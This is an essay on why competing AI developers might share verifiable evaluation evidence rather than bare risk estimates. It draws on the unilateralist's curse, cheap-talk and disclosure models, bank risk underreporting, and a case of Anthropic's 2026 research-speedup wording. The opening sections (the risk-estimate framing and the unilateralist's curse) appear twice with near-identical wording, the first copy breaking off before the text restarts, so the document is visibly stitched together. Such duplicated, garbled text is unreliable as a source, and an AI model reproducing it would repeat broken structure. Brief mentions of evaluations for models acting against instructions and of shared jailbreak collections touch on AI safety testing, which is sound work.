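# Sharing verifiable evaluation evidence instead of risk estimates among competing AI developers

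## What developers would share: a risk estimate or the evidence behind it

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These tests, called evaluations, cover subjects such as hacking, biological weapons and the model's readiness to act against instructions. Each company uses the results to judge the risk. Competing developers who want to assess a dangerous step together can share those judgments, usually as a probability or a word such as "low". They can also share the evidence behind them in a form that outsiders can check. Sharing judgments is quick and reveals few secrets, but each developer has to take the others' word. Sharing evidence is slower and reveals more, but it lets rivals check for mistakes and lies.

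Suppose several developers have models of about the same ability, and each is thinking of publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Publication can't be undone once strangers have copied the weights. Each developer has tested its own model in private and has its own view of what a release would do.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a small model to show how separate decisions go wrong even if every developer means well. Each of N agents can take a step whose true value to everybody, V, is unknown. Each agent sees V plus its own random error and acts if the sum is above zero, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If V is −1, meaning the step is harmful,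 and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a lone agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, because the most optimistic one decides for all. If the four instead pool honest estimates and act only when the average is above zero, they wrongly act about 2% of the time. But if each reports a value one unit too high, an exaggeration no larger than the ordinary error, the average centers on zero and the chance of wrongly acting is back at 50%.

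The agents in this model care only about the common good, but developers also have revenue and market position at stake, which gives them reasons to lean in the same direction.

Bostrom and colleagues put sharing data and reasoning first among the remedies, but they noted that the data may itself be dangerous to spread, that people who have read the same file still disagree, and that it is hard to make everyone's honest probability common knowledge. Agents who cannot talk can instead set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from an estimated value of zero to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. This works only if each agent knows roughly how many others there are and trusts them to use the same rule, which is hard for competitors.

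*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is harmful overall. Its objection relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that a norm against acting alone might not have worked well historically, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that past societies may have deferred to authority so much that some unilateral action was a useful correction. I would not apply the objection to weight releases without more argument, because released weights cannot be recalled and the curse is strongest when an action is irreversible.

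## What developers would share: a risk estimate or the evidence behind it

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. These tests, called evaluations, cover subjects such as hacking, biological weapons and the model's readiness to act against instructions. Each company uses the results to judge the risk. Competing developers who want to assess a dangerous step together can share those judgments, usually as a probability or a word such as "low", or they can share the evidence behind them in a form that outsiders can check. Sharing judgments is quick and reveals few secrets, but the developers have to trust each other. Sharing evidence is slower and reveals more, but it lets rivals find mistakes or lies.

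Suppose several developers have models of about the same ability, and each is considering publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot undo the release. Each developer has tested its own model privately and has its own view of what a release would do.

### The unilateralist's curse

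*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses a small model to show how separate decisions can go wrong even if every developer means well. Each of N agents can take a step whose true value to everybody is V. Each agent sees V plus a random error and acts if the sum is above zero, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. Suppose the step is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A lone agent then takes it about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, because the most optimistic agent decides for all. If the four instead pool their estimates and act only on the average, they go wrong about 2% of the time, provided they report honestly. But if each reports a value one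 unit too high, an exaggeration no larger than the ordinary error, the average centers on zero and the chance of a wrong release returns to 50%.

The agents in this model care only about the common good. Developers also have revenue and market position at stake, which gives them reasons to err in the same direction.

Bostrom and colleagues put sharing data and reasoning first among the remedies, but they note that the data may be dangerous to spread, that people who have read the same file still disagree, and that it is hard to make everyone's honest probability common knowledge. Agents who cannot communicate can instead require a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, instead of zero. This works only if each agent knows roughly how many others there are and trusts them to use the same rule,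 which is a lot to ask of competitors.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* questions whether the curse does much harm. It draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that a norm against acting alone might have done poorly on the historical record, since mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that past societies may have deferred to authority so heavily that some unilateral action was a useful correction. The objection seems weakest for weight releases, where a mistake is permanent. But it is a fair warning about requiring every developer's consent before any of them may release. The most pessimistic estimate then decides, and good releases are blocked for the same statistical reason that bad ones go ahead when each developer decides alone.

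### From a test to a risk figure

A developer reaches a risk figure through a series of steps, and outsiders can check the early steps much better than the late ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body of six large developers, divides these steps into a capability assessment, which determines whether the model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, and a mitigation assessment, which determines whether safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. One such dangerous ability would be breaking into a company's computer network without human help.

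The developer starts by choosing tests, such as forty practice networks with known weaknesses. An outsider can read the list of tasks, but the reasons for picking these forty and dropping others may not be written down. Genuine tests can also measure the wrong thing. The Forum's example is the "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the player looks for a hidden string, and which may reward puzzle-solving more than real attacking skill.

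The next step is elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Logs, staff time records and computing bills document what a developer tried, but there is no record of what it didn't try. A results table can show the same zero whether the model failed after one afternoon of prompting or after three months of engineering.

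Scores are the easiest part to check. Someone with the transcripts can grade them again, and someone with the model can rerun the tests. Reruns will not match exactly because a model's outputs vary between runs, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that they often expose errors in the original setup, results that change a lot with a small change in the prompt, or biased scoring rules.

The argument that leads from test scores to a risk estimate is harder to verify than the scores themselves. To get from "the model broke into six of forty networks" to a statement about harm, the developer needs a threat model, an assumed path from the capability to the damage. That means estimating how many criminal groups would use the model, how many of them could already do without it, and how fast defenders would repair the holes. If the developer writes this argument down, a reviewer can check it for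 bad reasoning, including faults listed by the Frontier Model Forum, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence or overrating the limits of an adversary. But rerunning the tests won't settle whether thirty groups or three hundred would use the model. It is also uncertain how well test results predict the model's behavior elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test.

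The next step is to test the safeguards. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders can attack the safeguards and see whether they hold. If the weights are published, this step mostly no longer applies, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

Finally, someone weighs all the evidence and writes down an estimate such as "2%" or "low". This step leaves no record that another person could follow. Two honest experts with the same evidence might write 0.5% and 10%, and neither could show that the other had misreported a belief. Everyone can see the decision that follows, but they may not be able to see the threshold behind it. According to the Forum, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the deployment context and on the "broader risk landscape". A company has plenty of freedom in interpreting both.

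### Soft judgment and hard evidence

A soft judgment is a statement whose truth others cannot check, because it depends on how the speaker privately weighs the evidence. The clearest example is a developer's final estimate of risk, which is a soft judgment whether it is given as "2%" or "low". Hard evidence is a record or test that an outsider can verify or repeat, but it can still be weak evidence. For example, logs of a model failing to enter a network prove that those attempts failed, but they may be little help in predicting whether an attacker with better tools would succeed.

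Three kinds of hard evidence matter for developers who want to judge a risk together. For the network break-ins they would look something like this:

- Evaluation records are the full trace of a test: tasks, prompts, tools, every attempt, model outputs, scoring and exclusions. A rival would receive the logs of all four hundred attempts on the forty networks, including the twenty-three that the developer threw out after a server crash, and could count the successes again.
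- Proof of elicitation effort shows how hard the developer tried. It might consist of dated logs from two months of work by five engineers, with the score after each round of improvements, so that a rival can see whether the score was still climbing when the work stopped.
- Model access lets outsiders run tests of their own. An independent tester, or a rival's staff, would set the model loose on practice networks that the developer has never seen, with its refusals switched off. Access comes in many degrees, from ordinary use to something close to what the developer's own staff have.

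A risk estimate, by contrast, might be a single sentence such as "We judge the model's ability to break into networks to be low." The statement could be true and sincere, but a rival who doubts it has no evidence to check.

### What competitors publish and exchange today

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows how much a short risk estimate can leave out. It concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field is "very low". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, examined the case for that claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Opus 4.6 had scored too close to the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question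 was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

As METR pointed out, the lowest option fits any probability from 0 to 50%. Five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen a higher option. When Anthropic followed up with them, four switched to the lowest one, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

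METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had been forced to rely on the evidence in the original report. So the verdict was probably right, but the published evidence for it was thin. A competitor who had received only the words "very low" could not have discovered either fact. METR could because it had its own test results and because Anthropic had shown it unpublished material, including the survey questions.

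Between themselves, developers have one formal channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) the participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Whatever they share must fall into one of three categories:

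- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum did not say how much they had shared. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members.

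The third category comes closest to what a joint judgment would need. A member could use it to warn the others that its model had learned to break into networks, and could presumably attach test results. But the Frontier Model Forum does not list risk estimates or full evaluation records as things to share. Its nine permitted uses for shared information include improving evaluations and safeguards and informing each company's internal safety policies, but not deciding together whether to release a model. The Forum defends this narrow scope by arguing that sharing depends on trust and stops if participants fear losing a competitive advantage or facing penalties and lawsuits. That is sensible for exchanging jailbreaks, but it does not reduce the unilateralist's curse, especially since developers such as Mistral and SpaceXAI are not among the Forum's six members.

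More of the movement in 2026 has been toward outside assessors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, more than a hundred signatories backed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that outside testers placed within a company be open about their methods, findings and the kind of access they had. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies in a voluntary White House accord, including Nvidia and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026.

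Common standards may follow. OpenAI said in September that it was working on a standards body with other large developers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays details from unnamed sources, who describe a self-regulator like the one for American brokers. It would set standards for tests before release, certify outside auditors and launch by early 2027. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce its standards. Ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have also signed a "Paris call", promising to allow some independent testing and to disclose their models' capabilities and risks. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*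 was published.

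## Why a developer's risk estimate is easy to shade

A developer that sends its competitors only a final risk estimate can shade it, which means moving it away from what the developer believes by an amount too small or too vague for anyone to prove false. In the example of four developers who decide by their average estimate, an exaggeration no larger than the ordinary error was enough to eliminate the whole gain from pooling.

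Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the listener can't check. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, cheap talk fails completely when a firm asks job applicants how good they are, because they all say they are good. Competing developers are in a better position because their interests partly overlap. Each would like its own model to look somewhat safer than it is, but none wants the group to allow a disaster.

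### How much an unverifiable message can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled this mixture of shared and conflicting interests. A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects both. They proved that the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

Let x be the risk of a release, between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows x. The group wants to act on x, but the developer wants it to act as if the risk were x − b, where b measures the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the group's action and the action that side wants.

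The group cannot get exact reports under these conditions. If it believed every figure, a developer with b = 0.1 that knows the risk is 0.5 would report 0.4. If the group learned to add 0.1 to each report, the developer would report 0.3. However the group interprets reports, the developer can send the one meant for a risk 0.1 lower.

A coarse report can still be credible. Suppose the developer may say only "below t" or "above t". The group then acts on the middle of the interval it hears, which is t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly t must be indifferent between the two messages, so the value it wants the group to act on, t − b, must lie halfway between t/2 and (1 + t)/2. Solving for t gives t = 1/2 + 2b, which is 0.7 when b = 0.1. The group acts on 0.35 after "below 0.7" and on 0.85 after "above 0.7". A developer that knows its risk is 0.75 wants the group to act on 0.65.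 That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the developer reports the higher risk truthfully, because lying would lower the group's estimate too far.

Finer reports fail again because each interval has to be 4b narrower than the one below it. With b = 0.1, a third interval would need a negative width. Once b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible, and the message carries no information. The table shows the most informative set of messages for several biases, with the typical error (root mean square) that remains in the group's estimate.

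| Bias b | Messages the group can believe | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the exact figure | 0 |
| 0.05 | below 0.53; 0.53 to 0.87; above 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | below 0.7; above 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | below 0.9; above 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.29 |

Competitors learn a good deal when a developer reports a high risk and much less when it reports a low one, because the low report is vaguer. With b = 0.1, "below 0.7" covers more than two thirds of the scale, while "above 0.7" covers only the remaining 0.3.

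This also hurts the developer. At b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041 with the two-message report, but would be only 0.010 if the group always learned x exactly. A biased developer would therefore do better if it could commit to telling the truth. It can't do that with words, because whatever x it learns, it has the same reason to report a slightly lower number. Evidence that others can check would let it make that commitment.

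These figures are for a single message. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, allowed a long exchange and found that it improves the outcome for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.35). So a developer with b = 0.3, whose single message would be worthless, could still convey something in conversation. For smaller biases, two rounds are enough to get the best result that talking can give. Even a long exchange does not give the group the exact figure.

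The model also assumes that everyone knows b, but competitors have to guess how biased each developer is. Applying the same correction to everyone penalizes honest developers. If the group doubles every figure it receives, a developer that honestly reports 4% is treated as an 8% risk, and it would have to report 2% to be understood correctly.

Most people also dislike lying, and companies fear being caught at it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds a cost of misreporting to the model. Senders still exaggerate, and listeners partly allow for it, but however high the cost, some senders with different information make the same claim, the most favorable one available. For risk estimates, that claim would be something like "negligible" or "very low", so a developer with an even safer model would have no stronger claim to make. Kartik contrasts cheap talk with a second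 line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under certain conditions every sender then discloses, because listeners take silence as bad news.

### Why later outcomes do not correct the figure

The obvious way to penalize a developer for misreporting risk is to check its record. Weather forecasters issue probabilities every day, and anyone can compare them with the weather. Forecasters do this with scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports r has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) + (r − q)², which is lowest when they report honestly and r equals q.

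When forecasts are scored by squared error, understating the risk of a rare event adds very little to the expected penalty. Suppose a developer believes that a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe but reports 0.1%. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.0099, and the understatement adds only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain and reports 3% also understates the risk tenfold, but the added penalty is 900 times as large. Even if the catastrophe happens, the developer's penalty is 0.998, compared with 0.980 for an honest report.

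A different scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can penalize the understatement more heavily. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule, reporting 0.1% instead of an honest 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.014, about a quarter of the expected penalty for the honest report. But the developer incurs the extra penalty only if there is a catastrophe. In the other 99 cases out of 100, it gets a better score than if it had reported 1%. A company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe, or expects nobody to be left to collect the penalty, has little reason to care about it.

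A long record doesn't help much either. If the true risk is 1% per release, the chance of 100 releases without a catastrophe is about 37%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is about 90%. A clean record of 100 releases therefore favors the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 takes around 330 clean releases. As long as nothing happens, each release makes an understated figure look a little better, which makes it harder to catch a developer that shades. Exactly one catastrophe in 100 releases would favor 1% over 0.1% by only about 4 to 1.

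Even this overstates what the method can show, because it treats all the releases as repeated trials with the same risk. Each new model is more capable than the last, so 50 safe releases of weaker models are little evidence that the next one is safe.

Developers could instead score each other on events that happen often. Each could forecast how many of forty unfamiliar networks an outside tester will get its model to break into, or how many serious cases of misuse it will find in the first three months. Scoring these forecasts would expose a careless or dishonest developer within a year or two. But the final risk estimate would still go unscored, so a developer could make its other forecasts carefully and shade that one. A good record on hacking tests also proves little about a developer's judgment of how many criminals would use the model, which may account for most of the difference between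 an estimate of 1% and one of 0.1%.

### Banks that supply their own risk figures

Nobody has measured how much AI developers shade their risk estimates. The closest comparison is bank regulation, where companies with money at stake report their own risk and researchers have enough data to test the reports. Under the international Basel rules, a large bank may make its own estimate of the probability that each borrower will default. The higher the estimates, the more capital (roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. Capital is expensive, so banks gain from low estimates.

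In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the default probabilities that different banks assigned to the same borrower. Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. Each bank estimates the borrower's default probability, so any difference between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. This held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which makes it hard to attribute the pattern to some banks having more optimistic models. Across whole portfolios the differences reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as 33%.

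They also found that the risk estimates of poorly capitalized banks explained the interest rates on their loans less well than the estimates of well-capitalized banks did. One would expect this if the poorly capitalized banks had a more accurate figure in mind when they set the rates, although it doesn't prove that anyone lied.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines a risk estimate that can be checked against outcomes. A bank reports a "value at risk" for its trading business, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should exceed its figure about 0.6 times a quarter, however much capital it has. The paper compares large banks' capital with the number of such days in the following quarter. After their capital fell, banks exceeded their reported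 figures substantially more often. The effect was strongest in banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

Banks did this even though regulators penalize it. The Basel rules of that period raised a bank's capital requirement once its losses had exceeded its figure five times in 250 trading days. But that test is weak, even with a new outcome every day. A bank that reports honestly will fail by bad luck in about 11% of years, and a bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as it claims will still pass in about 44% of years. A regulator checking an estimate of a 1% or 0.1% chance of catastrophe per release would have a handful of outcomes a year instead of 250.

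The analogy has limits. A bank knows exactly how much capital a lower risk estimate saves, while an AI developer gains something harder to quantify, such as an earlier release or less pressure from competitors. Banks also report to supervisors who can inspect their models, which should make shading harder for them than for AI developers. AI has no counterpart to the syndicated loans so far, because each developer normally estimates the risk of only its own model. There is no second estimate to compare unless outsiders assess the same model.

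### Anthropic's August 2026 estimate of its research speed

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public wording with its private estimate, but one exception is how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, which it reaches when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. These commitments are expensive, so it matters a great deal to the company whether the speedup is 1.9 or 2.1 times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, so the company writes both the estimate and the threshold it compares the estimate with.

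In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had given its research a significant boost, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had also reviewed the February report, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

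In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

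The public sentence fairly reports that Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, but it leaves out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. As a hypothetical example, if the central estimate were 1.9 and the typical error 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 would be about 37%. A competitor who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" and assumes a central estimate of 1.5, with the same error, would put that chance at about 5%. A group of developers that had agreed to tighten security whenever the chance passed 20% would act on the first number but not the second.

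A fixed threshold makes it easy to shade an estimate without saying anything false. It divides all possible speedups into two groups, much like the messages "above 0.7" and "below 0.7" in Crawford and Sobel's model, and speedups of 1.2 and 1.97 fall in the same group. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing a range along with its central estimate.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company gave METR the private version, and METR published its disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. Anthropic also had a reason for its wording, since it believed the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The quantity is hard to estimate precisely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid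 Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR was just as cautious in a separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in that assessment. The case shows that even an honest developer has a lot of latitude in choosing its words, and a less honest one would have at least as much.

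METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low also limits how much the wording could have misled competitors. From the public report, a competitor would have correctly concluded that Anthropic's models were not about to cause a disaster, but might not have reached the right answer about whether Anthropic should already have stronger security in place. By November, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's latest filing for a stock market listing said that the company had now crossed its own line, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models. That doesn't settle whether it had crossed the line in August.

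## When verifiable evidence forces disclosure, and when it does not

If rivals can check a developer's evidence, the developer can't easily falsify it, but it can still withhold some of it. A developer that ran ten evaluations might share the six with reassuring results and not mention the other four. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, rivals assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the developer does better by sharing all ten. They call this result unraveling.

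### The unraveling argument

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal each one, and he may be vague, but he can't say anything false. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

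Suppose that each developer has a safety score between 0 and 1 that others can verify, where 1 is safest and every score is equally likely. Each developer wants the group to think its score is as high as possible. If nobody discloses, the group can only assume the average, 0.5, for everyone, so every developer with a score above 0.5 gains by disclosing it. The developers who stay silent then all have scores below 0.5, and the group assumes their average, 0.25. Now those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by disclosing, and the group's assumption about the rest falls to 0.125. After five rounds only developers with scores below about 0.03 are still silent, and after ten rounds only those below about 0.001.

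The rounds only illustrate the logic, since a developer that can think them through will disclose immediately. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's notes for a Stanford course, gives a short proof for any continuous distribution of scores over a bounded range. Suppose the group assumes that silent developers have some score P above the lowest possible score. Every developer scoring above P discloses, so the silent ones score P or less, and their average is below P. The group's assumption was therefore too high, and the same argument rules out every assumption except the lowest possible score.

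In Crawford and Sobel's model of unverifiable messages, a developer with a bias of 0.1 could credibly send only two messages. The developers in this example are far more biased, because each wants the highest possible score whatever the truth is. The group still learns almost every score exactly, because the developers can withhold evidence but can't lie.

Unraveling needs all of these conditions:

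- The group knows that the developer has the evidence.
- The group can verify the evidence, and it concerns the model that the group is deciding about.
- Disclosing costs the developer nothing.
- The group responds to every small improvement in the evidence, so a developer always gains by looking slightly safer.
- The developer did not choose in secret which evidence to collect.
- The group is skeptical of silence, and developers expect it to be.

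AI developers often don't meet the conditions under which verifiable evidence forces disclosure. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that nine AI providers' public documentation and standard access were generally not enough to verify that the model they had evaluated was the one they were serving to customers. So a complete and genuine test record may describe a different model from the one in use.

There is also little sign of unraveling in what developers promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety policies of twelve companies. Scores for transparency about evaluation results ran from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest. If rivals and the public treated silence as proof of bad results, the lowest-scoring companies would have had a strong reason to catch up. The grades measure commitments rather than disclosures and date from December 2025, so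 they are only rough evidence.

### When a developer may have nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that managers can withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings, because investors don't know whether a manager has any information. Investors therefore can't distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

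Let p be the probability that a developer has a safety score. With probability 1 − p it has none, perhaps because it hasn't run the test, and it can't prove this. Scores are again uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose that developers with scores below some threshold t stay silent. The silent developers are then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all developers have no score, and their average is 0.5. A share pt are hiding a score, and their average is t/2. The average over everyone who is silent is

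[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p.

| Chance p that a developer has a score | Developers stay silent below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
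|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

With p = 0.5, a developer that knows its score is 0.05 can stay silent and the group will treat it as a 0.41. This hurts developers that really have no score, because the group also treats them as a 0.41 although their average is 0.5. The threshold falls slowly as p rises. Even if 99 developers in 100 have run the test, those with the worst 9% of scores can still hide them.

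The group can't fix this by becoming more suspicious. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium estimate for silent developers is already the lowest average they could have, whichever of them are hiding evidence. If the group assumed 0.2 for silent developers when p is 0.5, its estimate would be too low on average. It may still want to adopt such a rule to push developers into testing, but the rule would be a penalty rather than an estimate.

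Smith's example of where this model fits is a drug company whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders don't know. AI evaluations are often like this. The same could be true even of tests by outsiders working inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers several ways of reporting such assessments to the public, including disclosing nothing, not even that the assessment took place. This protects sensitive information and may make developers more willing to let the assessors in, but a competitor could not tell a developer with an alarming assessment from a developer with none.

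A milder option is to announce that an assessment took place without saying what it found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts the missing findings as a drawback, and they are one for a member of the public reading a single announcement. But the announcement is very useful to skeptical competitors because it raises p to 1 for that assessment. They can then ask for the findings and draw their own conclusion if the developer refuses.

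Sometimes everyone knows a developer has evidence, but not how much. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, uses the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately for a while before it accepts outside money. Investors don't know when the private period started, so the manager can drop the early months and show only the recent record. However long that record is, investors can't rule out earlier losses. Suppose the fund's weekly results, oldest first, were bad, bad, good, bad, good, good, good. Investors care about the number of good weeks minus bad weeks. The last three weeks give a difference of 3, and so do the last five. In Jiang's equilibrium the manager reports at least the last five, because showing only three would make the fund look like one with nothing more to show. The manager may still leave out the two bad weeks at the start.

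An AI developer that tests successive versions of a model could leave out early results by claiming that its serious testing began in the third month. Jiang attributes such failures of disclosure to the sender's inability to prove that it has no further evidence. A public start date for testing is a simple remedy in this case.

### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling also stops early if disclosure has a cost. Suppose disclosing costs c, in the same units as the uniform safety score. A developer discloses only if its score exceeds the group's assumption about silent developers by at least c. If developers with scores below T stay silent, the group assumes T/2 for them. The developer at the threshold gains T − T/2 by disclosing, which must equal c, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent, and the group assumes a score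 of 0.1 for each of them. A developer with a score of 0.19 is underrated but stays silent, because disclosing would cost 0.1 and gain it only 0.09. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

This silence is less harmful than the silence in Dye's model. The group knows that every silent developer has a low score, and the score it assumes for them is never wrong by more than c. The range of hidden scores also shrinks in proportion to the cost. If showing evidence only to a few people bound to secrecy lowered the cost from 0.1 to 0.02, only scores below 0.04 would stay hidden.

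According to Smith, costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a company clearly has the information. His examples include companies that redact parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and managers who refuse to give amounts, places and dates on calls with analysts. Costs probably also explain silence about hacking tests at a company with a large, well-known testing team. Silence about an obscure risk, which the company may never have studied, fits Dye's model better. A group that doesn't know why a company is silent can't say how bad the hidden result is likely to be.

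Smith also concludes that a developer that doesn't yet know its own score would prefer an arrangement in which nobody discloses. It expects to be average, and disclosure doesn't change the group's average opinion of developers, so it expects to bear the cost of disclosing and gain nothing. In the model, competing developers could therefore all expect to gain by agreeing not to disclose. The model leaves out the value of the information to everyone else, and to the developers themselves if better decisions prevent a disaster. Smith notes that society may well benefit from disclosures that cost the company something.

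### When the decision is yes or no

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can buy slightly more whenever the product looks slightly better. But a group deciding whether a release may go ahead can only approve or block it, so a developer that has already won approval gains nothing by proving that its model is even safer. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that high-quality senders in such cases may not mind if the receiver confuses them with lower-quality ones.

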